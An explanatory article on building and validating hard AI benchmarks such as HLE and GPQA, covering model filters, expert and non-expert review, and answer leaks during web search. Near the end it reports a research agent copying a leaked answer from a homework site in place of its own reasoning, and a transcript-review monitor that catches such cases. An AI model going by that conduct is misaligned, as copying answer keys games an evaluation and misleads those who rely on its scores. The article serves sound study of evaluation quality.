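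HLE's requirement that all models fail together is good protection against questions that pass by chance. If each of six models solves a question half the time, a writer with ten tries against just one of them is almost certain to see a failure. The chance that all six fail on the same try is only 1.6%, or about 15% over ten tries. The six-model figures assume that the models fail independently, but they probably share many weaknesses, so the true chance would be higher.

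A benchmark maker could also run each model several times on every draft and reject the draft if any response is correct. This nearly eliminates lucky passes, but it also removes more sound questions, including hard ones that a model solves only occasionally, while removing almost no questions with wrong keys. The share of wrong keys therefore rises, by the formula above. A limit on the number of tries per question doesn't have this drawback.

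### Why filtered models score above zero

The filter models score slightly above zero on HLE's exact-match questions, even if they all failed every one of those questions during filtering, because the filter recorded one response and the later evaluation recorded another. Suppose a model always solves 500 of 1,000 drafts and has a 10% chance of solving each of the others. About 450 drafts will survive the filter. If the model answers those questions again, it will get about 45 right, a score of 10%.

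HLE's multiple-choice rule adds to this, since it lets through questions that one model answered correctly. Changes to the models probably contributed too. The launch evaluation used versions of GPT-4o and o1 from November and December 2024, but the call for questions opened in September, so some drafts may have been tested against earlier versions. HLE deliberately kept the questions that models got right in the final evaluation.

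A score near zero therefore mostly shows that the filter worked. If one took an easy quiz on which a model scores 90% and deleted every question it got right, its score would fall close to zero without the model having become any less capable. Phang and colleagues advised against measuring a filtered benchmark's difficulty with the models that filtered it, but the opening chart of the HLE paper does this. It shows GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5, all of them filter models, scoring well on older benchmarks and badly on HLE. The paper acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design.

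Models outside the filter give a better idea of HLE's difficulty. These are the launch scores on text-only questions from the preprint:

| Model | Used as a filter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4% |

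HLE was clearly hard for the other models as well, and there is no consistent sign that the filter models did worse than they should have. Grok 2, which no draft had to defeat, scored below three of the four filter models. o3-mini outscored o1, which looks more suspicious, but its lead came largely from mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%), where it may simply have been better. It scored lower than o1 in the humanities. The 0.7-point gap between DeepSeek-R1 and o1 is too small to interpret, given the statistical error and that only o1 had been a filter.

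### When a filter is worth using

The best practical argument for a filter is that it saves experts' time. HLE's reviewers, who had graduate degrees, needed an estimated three to five minutes per question. Reviewing each of the 57,000 or so unsuccessful attempts once would have taken them roughly 2,900 to 4,800 hours. That is an upper estimate, since many attempts were probably versions of the same question, but even a fraction of it would be a lot of work. A filter also tells writers immediately when a question is too easy.

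A filter also guarantees headroom, the room for scores to rise. In 2019, the SuperGLUE team asked researchers for tasks for its language benchmark, but had to leave out most of them because BERT already did as well as crowdworkers. Testing the ideas on BERT first would have saved much work. Headroom also makes improvements easier to detect. As Bowman and Dahl point out, an improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's errors as one from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions. A benchmark that depends on expert writers could not grow that much, so its makers need questions that models still get wrong.

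However, a filter accepts any question that models fail, whatever the reason. A writer under pressure to defeat six models may turn to trick wording, an obscure fact or a known model weakness, such as reading cluttered images. The HLE preprint says that questions which defeat models "could simply be adversarial to models without testing advanced knowledge", and gives this as the reason for having two rounds of human review.

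A filter seems a reasonable way to choose which drafts an expert should review, but a poor way to decide which questions are good. It is most useful when it is clear exactly what a model's success would mean. For *HEUREKABENCH*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) wanted questions in single-cell biology that an AI agent could answer only by analysing a dataset. They automatically removed questions that models could answer from what they had learned in training, then checked the rest by hand for duplicates and invented content. If a model can answer a question without the data, the question does not test data analysis, so there is good reason to remove it even if it is difficult. A question with a wrong answer key can still pass such a filter, so the manual check remains necessary.

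### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark published in November 2026 by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, uses a model filter for almost the opposite purpose. It measures how reliably models handle tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers started with failures that people had shared on social media, used them to decide which basic skills to test, and then wrote new questions for each skill.

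Kelly and colleagues ran every new question four times on each of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept it if at least one of the 20 responses was wrong. A question that each model solves 95% of the time has a 64% chance of passing this test, whereas HLE would have rejected nearly all such questions. Accepting them would be a flaw in HLE, but Kelly and colleagues were looking for questions that models occasionally get wrong, and repeated runs made those failures easier to catch.

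A question with a wrong answer key would pass even more easily, because it would be rejected only if the models matched that key 20 times in a row. But unlike a question about the tendons in a hummingbird's tail, these questions are easy enough for anyone to check the key, for example by counting the mugs.

The final benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The filter left little room for improvement on single tries, and much of the remaining room comes from stricter scoring.

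Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that a model had failed and that had "shock value", meaning a wrong answer would look absurd. Their benchmark can show whether one model is more consistent than another on such questions, but not how often a model will fail at everyday tasks, because it leaves out the questions that all five models answered correctly every time.

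## Having other experts check the answers

Draft questions contain their writers' mistakes, and a model filter raises the share of wrong answer keys among the questions it lets through. Finding those mistakes takes another person who knows the field. Benchmark makers use "expert review" to mean anything from spending an afternoon solving a problem to spending a few minutes reading one, so the phrase alone is a poor guide to how far to trust an answer key.

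### Solving, reading and screening

An expert validator can solve a question without seeing the answer key, check the key and rationale for mistakes, or judge only whether the question fits the benchmark's guidelines.

| Check | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solving blind | Wrong keys, ambiguous wording, missing information | Mistakes the expert shares with the writer |
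| Reading the key and rationale | False steps, unstated assumptions, sources that don't support the answer | Other ways to read the question, plausible but wrong steps |
| Screening against guidelines | Subjective, open-ended, badly formatted or overly easy questions | Most wrong keys |

Blind solving is the most demanding test of an answer key, because the expert commits to an answer before seeing the writer's. For example, HLE's hummingbird question is ambiguous about how to count the tendons, so an expert who counted them differently from the writer would give a different number. If the expert sees the key first, they will work out which count the writer meant and may never notice the other one.

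If an expert's answer differs from the answer key, either could be wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the key is right, since an expert can choose the same option by luck or for a bad reason.

Reading the rationale is quicker and can show where an error lies. But the reader follows the writer's reasoning and tends to accept assumptions that someone solving the problem from scratch would have questioned. Screening is quicker still, but a well-worded question with a wrong answer key will usually pass.

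The first two checks work well together if the expert solves the question before reading the rationale. An expert who reads the rationale first already knows the answer, so their attempt is no longer a blind test.

Some benchmark makers assign different reviewers to each check. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes QuestBench, a set of 256 questions in the humanities and social sciences written by students at Peking University. Two reviewers verified each answer, two audited the grading criteria and two looked for shortcuts. A question with a wrong answer or a shortcut was rejected. If the criteria were unclear, the organisers revised them and restarted the review from the answer check.

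### GPQA's two expert validators

Rein and colleagues hired 61 contractors for GPQA through Upwork, a freelancing site. Two online summaries of their paper, both titled *GPQA* and one of them from aicatnews, describe the sequence of steps.

An expert wrote a question with four options and explained why one was right and the others wrong. The question was supposed to be answerable without the options. A second expert in the same field answered it and suggested improvements, and the writer revised it. A third expert in that field then answered the revised version, while three non-experts tried it with web access. After answering, the second and third experts each read the writer's explanation and said whether the writer's answer now seemed uncontroversially correct.

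GPQA therefore combined blind solving with reading, in the right order. But it allowed only one revision, between the two validations, so the second expert's comments came too late to improve the question. In a post on an NYU blog, one of GPQA's makers gives an example from quantum physics. The first expert got the question wrong, admitted a careless mistake and liked the question a lot. The second pointed out that the question wrongly referred to the Kraus operators of a quantum state, but this wording stayed in. Only channels, the processes that change a state, have such operators.

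According to the post, the question also contained a wrong formula, but an outside physicist could still confirm the keyed option from general conditions that a valid answer must meet. Agreement among experts on an answer is therefore not evidence that the question's wording is sound, though a faulty question with a correct key is less harmful than a wrong key. QuestBench's rule of restarting the review after a revision would let experts check the new wording, but it would take more of their time.

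### From 65% to 74%

Expert validators matched the answer key 65% of the time on the 546 questions in GPQA's extended set. Ignoring accidental matches, this means at most about 35% of the questions are faulty. The real share should be lower, because experts also make mistakes on sound questions.

GPQA reviewed every expert response to identify disagreements caused by the expert's own mistake. In 25% of the cases where an expert had disagreed with the answer key, the expert explicitly acknowledged or described a mistake. Counting these cases as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65% to 74%, since a quarter of the 35% that disagreed is about 9 percentage points.

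The second experts' agreement rate depends on how generously one reads their explanations. The *GPQA* summary reports that they gave 191 answers that differed from the key, and that in 46% of these they acknowledged a mistake or showed that they understood the writer's reasoning. Counting all of those as agreement would put the rate at about 81%. After reading the question writers' explanations, about 85% accepted the keyed answer.

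The higher figures include more answers that the question writers persuaded the experts to accept, rather than ones the experts worked out themselves. Some of the increase must come from experts recognising real mistakes, but nobody knows how much comes from deference to a confident explanation. GPQA's estimate of 74% to 76% is sensibly near the cautious end.

About 80% of the first experts, who saw the questions before revision, accepted the answer after reading the explanation. The rise to 85% in the second group would fit with revision having helped, though the two groups may also have differed in ability.

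The NYU post suggests treating the agreement rate as the highest informative score. If models learn to answer sound questions before they learn to match incorrect answer keys, improvements beyond 74% on the extended set would increasingly come from predicting the writers' mistakes. The faulty questions would hardly have mattered for GPT-4, which scored 39% on that set.

### The rule behind GPQA Diamond

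Rein and colleagues cut the 546 questions to a main set of 448, then to the 198 of GPQA Diamond. For the main set, at least one of the two experts generally had to match the answer key. For Diamond, either both experts had to match it, or one had to match it and the other had to clearly explain their own mistake. Most non-experts also had to get each Diamond question wrong.

If the experts' 81% accuracy on Diamond, as reported by aicatnews, averages both experts' answers, the exception for explained mistakes let in about 74 questions, out of 198, that one expert had answered wrongly. aicatnews leaves out this exception and writes that both experts had to agree, but if both had matched the answer key on every question, their accuracy would have been 100%.

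The 81% is also poor evidence of Diamond's quality, because GPQA's makers chose the questions partly by whether these same experts had answered correctly.

The rule requires two experts to support every Diamond question, but some of that support may be accidental. The NYU post puts the share of sound questions between 74% and 100%. Its author guessed that accidental matches were rare but had not measured them, and could think of only one way to do so, which was to have the writers and validators meet and compare their reasoning on each question.

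Later model scores suggest the guess was about right. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* also lists the top models at about 95%. If a quarter of the answers in the key were wrong, those models would have had to give most of the same wrong answers to score that high. They could have memorised the answers, which have been public for years, so the scores are not conclusive. labindex, a website that describes benchmarks, cites an Epoch AI estimate that 5% to 10% of Diamond questions are invalid.

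### How much two matches are worth

An example with invented numbers can illustrate the benefit of a second expert. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 draft questions (15%) have wrong answer keys. An expert who answers a question without seeing the key matches a right key 75% of the time and a wrong key 10% of the time. The benchmark's makers keep a question only if two experts match its key.

If the experts' mistakes are independent, both match a right key 56% of the time (0.75²) and a wrong key 1% of the time (0.1²). The makers therefore keep 478 of the 850 sound questions and one or two of the 150 faulty ones. Only about 0.3% of the remaining keys are wrong, but the makers discard 44% of the sound questions.

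In general, if *e* is the share of drafts with wrong keys, *r* the chance that an expert matches a right key and *w* the chance that an expert matches a wrong one, the share of wrong keys after two matches is

*e w*² / [*e w*² + (1 − *e*) *r*²].

This result depends heavily on the experts making errors independently. Suppose that on 40% of the faulty questions, both experts make the same mistake as the writer, perhaps because all three learned it from the same textbook. On the rest, they match the wrong key 10% of the time, as before. About 61 faulty questions now survive, and 11% of the remaining keys are wrong.

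| Rule for keeping a question | Sound questions kept (of 850) | Wrong keys if experts err independently | Wrong keys if experts share 40% of the writers' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 850 | 15% | 15% |
| One expert, who must match | 638 | 2.3% | 9.8% |
| Two experts, at least one match | 797 | 3.5% | 8.8% |
| Two experts, both must match | 478 | 0.3% | 11.3% |

When validators share the writer's mistakes, the strictest rule leaves a larger share of wrong answer keys than a single expert does, because the second expert removes a quarter of the sound questions that the first one matched but only about 12% of the faulty ones. A benchmark maker who suspects shared mistakes should therefore look for a validator whose background differs from the writer's before paying for another with the same background.

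The exception in the Diamond rule recovers some of the lost questions. Suppose that when only one of two independent experts matches the answer key, the other admits a mistake on half of the sound questions and wrongly does so on a fifth of the faulty ones. The makers would then keep 638 sound questions, a third more than under the strict rule, and about 1% of the keys would be wrong. The exception seems worthwhile as long as experts seldom accept a wrong rationale.

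Requiring experts to agree with the answer key also makes a benchmark easier, because experts miss hard questions more often than easy ones. If, among questions with correct answer keys, each expert correctly answers 95% of the easier half and 55% of the harder half, then keeping only the questions that two experts both answer correctly would retain about 90% of the easier half and 30% of the harder half. The harder questions would fall from half of the set to about a quarter.

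With 15% wrong keys, the invented experts match the key 65% of the time overall, just as GPQA's did. Experts who solve 65% of questions would also match 65% of the time with no wrong keys, and so would experts who solve 85% if 26% of the keys were wrong. The match rate alone therefore doesn't establish that 15% of GPQA's original keys were wrong. Estimating that share also requires some evidence of the experts' own error rate, which is why GPQA's makers went through the experts' explanations.

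### HLE's two rounds of review

HLE's human review was mostly screening, with some reading of rationales. According to Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, the reviewers came from the company's Outlier platform and were trained for the task. They were also told to study at least ten examples that the organisers had already reviewed, according to the preprint *Humanity's Last Exam*.

In the first round, reviewers chose submissions in their own field, scored them and wrote feedback for the writers. For the second round, the organisers picked reviewers whose first-round feedback had been especially thorough. These reviewers scored the questions again with access to the earlier feedback, and the organisers used their comments when approving questions.

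| Score | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Discard | Discard |
| 1 | Major revisions needed, or too easy | Major revisions needed, or reviewer unsure |
| 2 | Some revisions needed, borderline difficulty | Minor revisions still needed |
| 3 | Okay: challenging, but below graduate level | Too easy, easily found online or artificially difficult |
| 4 | Great: graduate level or sufficiently challenging | Borderline: uninteresting, or a model got it right |
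| 5 | Top-notch | Okay to include |
| 6 | – | Top question in its category |
| Unsure | Doubts about the fit with the guidelines or about the answer | – |

The same score means different things in the two rounds. A question that scored 3 in the first round would typically get a 5 in the second, which was high enough for it to be included.

Reviewers mainly scored questions on difficulty, interest and the need for revision. In the first round, only the "unsure" option concerned whether the answer was right, and reviewers were to choose it if the answer did not convince them or the submitter seemed suspicious. A reviewer could give a question the highest score without confirming that its answer was correct.

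Reviewers were instructed to check whether the answer "makes sense as a possible response to the question". They could skip even this check if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. Because the benchmark's questions were very hard, this exemption must have covered a large part of the set. The check could also miss wrong answers. If a chemist submitted a reaction yield of 34% when the correct value was 43%, a reviewer following the instructions would have no reason to object, because both are possible responses.

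Second-round reviewers saw the earlier feedback, so their approval is also weaker evidence than an independent opinion. If the first reviewer missed a wrong step, the feedback would not have drawn attention to it.

The rule kept the work manageable. At three to five minutes per review and one to three reviews per draft, reviewing 13,000 drafts in the first round would have taken between 650 and 3,250 hours. The NYU post gives a rough figure of 15 minutes for one expert validation in GPQA. At that rate, having two experts solve each of the final 2,500 questions would have taken about 1,250 hours in total.

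HLE's makers might therefore have been able to have experts solve the public set blind, though not every draft. Fifteen minutes is probably too little for many HLE questions, especially in mathematics. Finding two suitable experts in each of more than a hundred subjects might have been harder than getting enough of their time. HLE's makers later had students solve samples of the questions in full.

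### FrontierMath's peer review

Besiroglu and colleagues had mathematicians review each FrontierMath problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. This was a closer check than HLE's because it included verifying the answer. They do not say whether reviewers tried the problems before seeing the solutions. If two people had each spent eight hours on each of the 338 problems now in the benchmark, the work would have taken about 5,400 hours.

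Reading a solution can replace solving the problem more reliably in mathematics than in other fields, because each step of a complete solution should follow from earlier steps or known theorems. A biologist who reads that a bone supports a certain number of tendons has no such steps to check. Even in mathematics, though, written solutions skip steps, and a reader may fill a gap with the same false assumption as the writer.

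Reading the solution is less suited to rating a problem's difficulty, because a reviewer who has seen the trick will find it hard to judge how long it would have taken to find. Trying the problem without seeing the solution would give direct evidence, even if the reviewer gave up after an hour.

Besiroglu and colleagues also arranged second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors requiring correction in about 5% of the problems. They considered this comparable to the error rates of other major machine learning benchmarks, such as ImageNet. The first reviewers had missed all the errors found in the second review, and the second reviewers presumably missed some too, so the true rate was probably higher than 5%. Epoch AI later addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, including problems added after this check.

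### What Cohen's kappa adds

Two reviewers can agree often without exercising much judgement. If both approve nearly everything, they will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the reviewers gave the same verdict, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept their own totals of approvals and rejections but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

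*BENCHCOMPASS* (Dong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports kappa for a benchmark on the payments industry. Four practitioners reviewed 30 cases together to align their standards, then divided the remaining candidates among themselves and met to settle the verdicts. They admitted 306 of 506 candidates. For a random sample of 60, another of the four repeated the review blind. The two verdicts matched on 57 (95%), and kappa was 0.900.

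These figures imply a chance agreement of 50%, since (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90. If both reviewers had approved 95% of the questions, chance agreement would have been 90.5%, and the same 57 agreements would have given a kappa of only 0.47. The high kappa therefore shows that the practitioners could consistently tell which candidates to reject. But with only 60 questions, the true kappa could plausibly be between about 0.8 and 1.

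"Blind" has a narrower meaning here than in GPQA, because the re-reviewers judged whether a question met the criteria for admission and did not have to answer it before seeing the key. The three disagreements were about borderline cases of how specific a question was to one payment provider or how useful it was for diagnosing a model's weaknesses. None involved an unsupported answer or incorrect grading criteria. Working through 30 cases together probably also increased the agreement. That is the purpose of such training, but it can spread one reviewer's mistaken idea to the other three.

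Kappa cannot detect such shared mistakes, and it rises when two experts accept the same wrong textbook answer. In the two-expert calculation above, the scenario with the most agreement on faulty questions also has the largest number of wrong answer keys.

For blind solving, the correction for chance agreement depends on the answer format. GPQA has four options, so the experts' 65% corrects to about 0.53, and 74% to about 0.65. On an exact-match question with thousands of plausible answers, chance agreement is close to zero, so the correction changes almost nothing. Two experts who independently reach the same nine-digit number therefore provide much better evidence for that answer than two who both choose option C.

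### When there is no second expert

Checking answers this way requires a second expert on the question's topic. Even in GPQA's fairly broad fields, about 9% of expert validators reported that they lacked sufficient expertise for their question. The experts' answers matched the answer key on 72% of chemistry questions, 67% of biology questions and 57% of physics questions. Physics covered nine subfields, so validators may often have come from a different one than the writer, which could explain the lower agreement. The physics questions may also have been worse or harder.

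At those rates, two independent experts would both match the answer key on about 52% of chemistry questions but only 33% of physics questions. A strict agreement rule can therefore shift a benchmark towards subjects in which specialists share more knowledge, even if nobody planned it.

QuestBench shows how quickly a benchmark can run out of reviewers in the same field. Its 85 student writers listed 37 fields, an average of 2.3 writers per field. They reviewed one another's questions, and each round required two reviewers, so many reviewers must have come from neighbouring fields. These reviewers could follow a documented source but were less likely to know of a rival interpretation.

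In a very small field, the only available validator may be the writer's former supervisor or co-author. That person is qualified to solve the question but likely to share the writer's mistakes, so the pessimistic column of the table above applies. An outsider is more independent but may wrongly reject a sound question. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports a disagreement rate of 25% on a health-related part of HLE when one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, and 18% when there are several reviewers and the writer replies.

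A benchmark maker can reduce the need for a second specialist by asking question writers for evidence that a competent expert in a related field can check. Dong and colleagues paired each candidate question with the passages from payment rules that supported its answer, so reviewers didn't have to know every rule from memory. In mathematics, a program that recomputes the answer can provide some of this evidence. Neither approach helps with a question based on the writer's own unpublished experiment, because the only evidence may be in their notebook.

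Benchmark makers could drop questions whose answers other experts haven't confirmed, but the benchmark would then lose some of the knowledge that is hardest to find elsewhere. They could instead keep these questions, mark them as unconfirmed, and publish scores with and without them. If a model does much worse on the unconfirmed questions than on comparable confirmed ones, the makers should suspect errors in the answer key before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge.

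## Testing whether skilled non-experts can find the answer online

Experts can agree on the answer to a question that anyone could look up on Wikipedia in a minute. To rule this out, benchmark makers can give the question to capable people from other fields and let them search the web. If experts usually answer correctly and these non-experts usually don't, the question requires something experts have that a web search doesn't provide. If the non-experts also succeed, the question mostly tests the ability to look things up.

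### GPQA's non-expert validators

The non-experts who tested GPQA's questions were about as well educated as the experts. According to aicatnews, each had or was working towards a PhD in a different field from the question's. Three of them tried each question after its writer had revised it. They could use any website but no AI assistants, and had to spend at least 15 minutes on each question. They spent 37 minutes on average, and GPQA's makers offered bonuses to encourage effort, so carelessness is unlikely to explain many of the failures.

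The non-experts answered 34% of the 546 questions in the extended set correctly, compared with 25% for blind guessing. "Google-proof" refers to this result, which is narrower than the term suggests because the non-experts worked alone and usually failed within about half an hour. Some of them would presumably have done better with a week and a good textbook.

Non-experts made three attempts at each of 546 questions, which took about 1,000 hours at 37 minutes per attempt. The two experts who validated each question needed about 270 hours in total, at roughly 15 minutes per validation, so the non-experts spent nearly four times as long.

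### What three answers show about one question

Suppose nobody outside the field can find the answer to a question, so all three non-experts guess among the four options. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.75³, or 42%, and the chance that exactly one is right is 3 × 0.25 × 0.75², also 42%. In the other 16% of cases, two or three are right by luck, and the answer looks easy to find when it isn't. If the non-experts had guessed on all 546 questions, this would have happened on about 85 of them.

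GPQA's main set excludes questions that all three non-experts answered correctly, and its Diamond subset includes only questions that at most one of the three answered correctly. The table shows how often a question would meet each condition, for different probabilities that a single non-expert answers it correctly.

| Chance that one non-expert is right | All three right (excluded from the main set) | At most one right (eligible for Diamond) |
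|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 2% | 84% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% |
| 75% | 42% | 16% |
| 90% | 73% | 3% |

Diamond's rule reliably removes questions that almost any non-expert can answer, but it keeps half of those that a non-expert has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Using 20 non-experts per question would separate these much better from questions that non-experts can only guess at. At most seven of the 20 would be right 90% of the time if they were all guessing, but only 13% of the time if each had a 50% chance. However, testing the extended set this way would take about 6,700 hours.

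Removing the answer options is a cheaper improvement. A guess then has almost no chance of being right, so one correct answer from an outsider is strong evidence that the answer can be found. Wrong answers also become more informative. With four options, three wrong answers are about three times as likely when outsiders can only guess as when they solve the question half the time. Without options, they are eight times as likely.

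GPQA's evidence therefore comes from the average score. Blind guessing on 1,638 attempts would nearly always score between 23% and 27%, so the non-experts clearly did better than chance, but it is less clear how. They could have found about 12% of the answers and guessed the rest, which would mean that about one question in eight is not Google-proof. Or they could have ruled out one wrong option on every question and guessed among the other three, which would give 33% and mean that searching helps a little on every question but rarely reveals the answer.

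Non-experts averaged lower on Diamond, at 22%, but Diamond was selected for questions that non-experts got wrong. That selection would lower the average even if the questions were no harder to look up. If non-experts had the same 34% chance of answering each question in the extended set correctly, keeping only those that at most one non-expert answered correctly would bring the average down to about 20%.

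### Knowledge or reasoning?

Experts scored about 31 points higher than the non-experts on the extended set. This gap is better evidence of the need for expertise than the non-experts' score alone. A wrong answer key lowers the non-experts' score, but it also lowers the experts' score, so it adds little or nothing to the gap.

Non-experts scored 43% in biology, 33% in physics and 31% in chemistry, and experts led by 24, 25 and 41 points, respectively. The lead was smaller in biology than in chemistry because non-experts did unusually well, and smaller in physics because experts did unusually badly. Reporting only the gap hides this difference, which matters when deciding how to improve the benchmark. The biology questions may need to be harder to look up, whereas the physics questions may need corrections or better-matched experts.

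The blog From the New World objects to Anthropic and others presenting GPQA as a test of reasoning. GPQA's makers chose questions that intelligent generalists cannot solve, so the blog argues that the benchmark by definition measures "highly specific domain expertise" and that a high score does not show that a model reasons better than people do.

The reply is that the non-experts probably lacked the ability to reason with unfamiliar concepts, which is a large part of expertise. They had the web, so they should often have found the answer if a question needed only a fact. They had also shown in their own fields that they could reason, so they should have managed questions that needed only general reasoning. A commenter on the blog who has a PhD in organic chemistry gives the example of a question whose answer was 16. The commenter suspects that most chemists with a doctorate would have had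 to write out all the forms of the molecule to answer it, and might have failed even then. GPT-4's results also fit the reply. Access to a search engine raised its score on the extended set only from 38.7% to 39.4%, and didn't raise its score on Diamond.

But some facts are hard to find. HLE's hummingbird question seems to need no reasoning beyond understanding the anatomical terms, yet a physicist who doesn't know which monograph to open could easily get it wrong. An outsider can also fail because the page with the answer uses a term they have never seen. The objection is therefore right about the test but goes too far about the questions. A gap between experts and outsiders shows that the outsiders lacked something, but not whether it was a fact or a skill.

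Separating questions that test reasoning from those that mainly test knowledge takes a different check. *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a 2026 study of how models reason about physics, started with 144 text-only, exact-match physics questions from HLE. A manual review of each question removed those that did not require several steps of physical reasoning, such as questions asking for the exponents in a little-known theory. That left 99, so nearly a third were unsuitable for testing reasoning. The share would probably be higher in a subject like history. Another option would be to give non-experts the relevant facts and definitions along with the question. If they then succeeded, the question mainly tested knowledge.

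### HLE's search audit

HLE used models instead of human searchers. It flagged a question as potentially searchable if a model answered it correctly with search tools but incorrectly without them. It used versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar models for this comparison. The team then checked each flagged question by hand and removed any whose answer was easy to find online.

Comparing models took far less human time than GPQA's test would have. Three non-experts each spending 37 minutes on every one of HLE's 2,500 questions would have needed about 4,600 hours in total. A model comparison is also easy to repeat when better search tools appear.

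The manual check was necessary because models' answers vary from one run to the next. If a model has an even chance of solving a question and search makes no difference, it will still be right with search and wrong without it 25% of the time. The check could not catch the opposite error, because nobody looked at questions where the models had failed to find an answer that was online.

*Humanity's Last Exam* reports that frontier models scored about the same after the audit as before. This would have been true even if many of the questions had been searchable. Suppose the benchmark had 3,000 questions and a model without search answered 240 of them correctly, or 8%. Removing 500 searchable questions that the model had failed would raise its score only to 9.6%. Comparing scores *with* search before and after the audit would be more informative, because a large fall would show that the audit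 had removed questions that search helped models answer.

### Scores with and without tools

Search agents improved soon after HLE's release. McKenna (2025) reported in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* that OpenAI's research agent scored 26.6% in February 2025, compared with about 9% for the best earlier models. The agent worked for five to 30 minutes on each task, somewhat like GPQA's non-experts. But it also used a newer model, o3, so search explains only part of the increase.

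Testing one system with and without web access gives a cleaner comparison. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using Alibaba's agent Tongyi Deep Research and 149 medical questions from HLE. The agent answered 23 correctly without search (15.4%) and 37 with it (24.8%). The questions were therefore not all Google-proof for the agent, although HLE's rules required every question to resist a quick search.

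The following scores are for larger models. Wang and colleagues quote the Grok 4 scores. The Claude Mythos Preview scores come from a web page, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, that restates Anthropic's results. The scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 come from jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*. The last column gives the gain as a share of the questions the model failed without tools.

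| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

The gain from tools, measured in points, shrank by more than half between the first model and the last, largely because the stronger models had fewer failures left to fix. As a share of failures, the gain was 16% to 18% for the first three models and 13% for Claude Fable 5. The remaining questions may be the ones whose answers are hard to find. Some of them probably have wrong answer keys, which honest research won't match.

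The tools in Anthropic's tests also included code execution, which must have helped with some of the mathematics questions. Search may therefore have contributed considerably less than the gains shown in the table.

Current AI models can answer most GPQA Diamond questions without searching. *GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A)* (Walker, 2026) lists five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that scored between 93.6% and 94.6% on Diamond without any tools, as of July 2026. The ban on AI assistants therefore matters more now than when Rein and colleagues ran their test. At that time, copying GPT-4's answers would have raised a non-expert's score from 34% to about 39%, whereas copying a current model's answers would give a score of around 95% on Diamond.

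A question can therefore still be "Google-proof" for people working without AI, yet we can learn almost nothing from this about what people can find out in practice. Testing people without AI is still useful for oversight experiments, but repeating GPQA's protocol would be harder today because search engines often show an AI-written answer above their links. The organisers would have to block these answers as well as chatbots.

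### When the answer key is online

A model with search can also succeed by finding the benchmark itself. This becomes more likely the longer a benchmark is public, as people copy and discuss its questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested this for MMLU, the older multiple-choice benchmark, by searching for the opening of 513 of its questions and reading the top five results. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of the questions. Some of these matches must be accidental, since a short answer like a number or common word can appear anywhere. The figure was 13.8% under a stricter rule that also required much of the question's wording to appear.

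Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of leak by what the agent finds:

- *Benchmark metadata*: the search results include addresses that point to a benchmark or a site that hosts exam questions.
- *Question context*: a page contains the question's wording or its source, but not the answer. The HLE paper is an example, since it prints the hummingbird question without the answer.
- *Explicit answer*: a page contains both the question and its answer.

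Tongyi Deep Research found metadata for 72 of the 149 HLE questions, but explicit answers for only three. On MedMCQA, a medical benchmark from 2022, it found explicit answers to 24% of the questions. When the agent found an explicit answer, its response was nearly always marked correct. In one case, it found the answer on Chegg, a homework site, and dropped its own reasoning to use that answer.

Wang and colleagues conclude that leaks can inflate scores on the HLE questions by up to 4%. That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 without any leak (20.8%). The figure is probably too high. The comparison assumes the two groups of questions are equally hard, and with so few questions the difference could easily be chance. The three explicit answers can account for at most two points. Even if the automatic detector missed some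 leaks, most of the agent's nine-point gain from search seems to have come from ordinary research.

Other agents may find more answers. On MedQA, another medical benchmark, Tongyi Deep Research found explicit answers to about 3% of the questions, while Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions. So a low leak rate for one agent doesn't show that a benchmark is safe with a better searcher. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of HLE, along with blogs and papers about it, so scores with tools may be too high.

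For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic blocked a list of websites during the HLE test. A second model then read every transcript and flagged any in which Claude seemed to have found the answer on a page about HLE. Staff checked the flagged transcripts and marked confirmed cases as incorrect. This is strict, because Claude might have solved some of those questions anyway. The main weakness is that the reviewing model may miss a leak on an ordinary-looking page.

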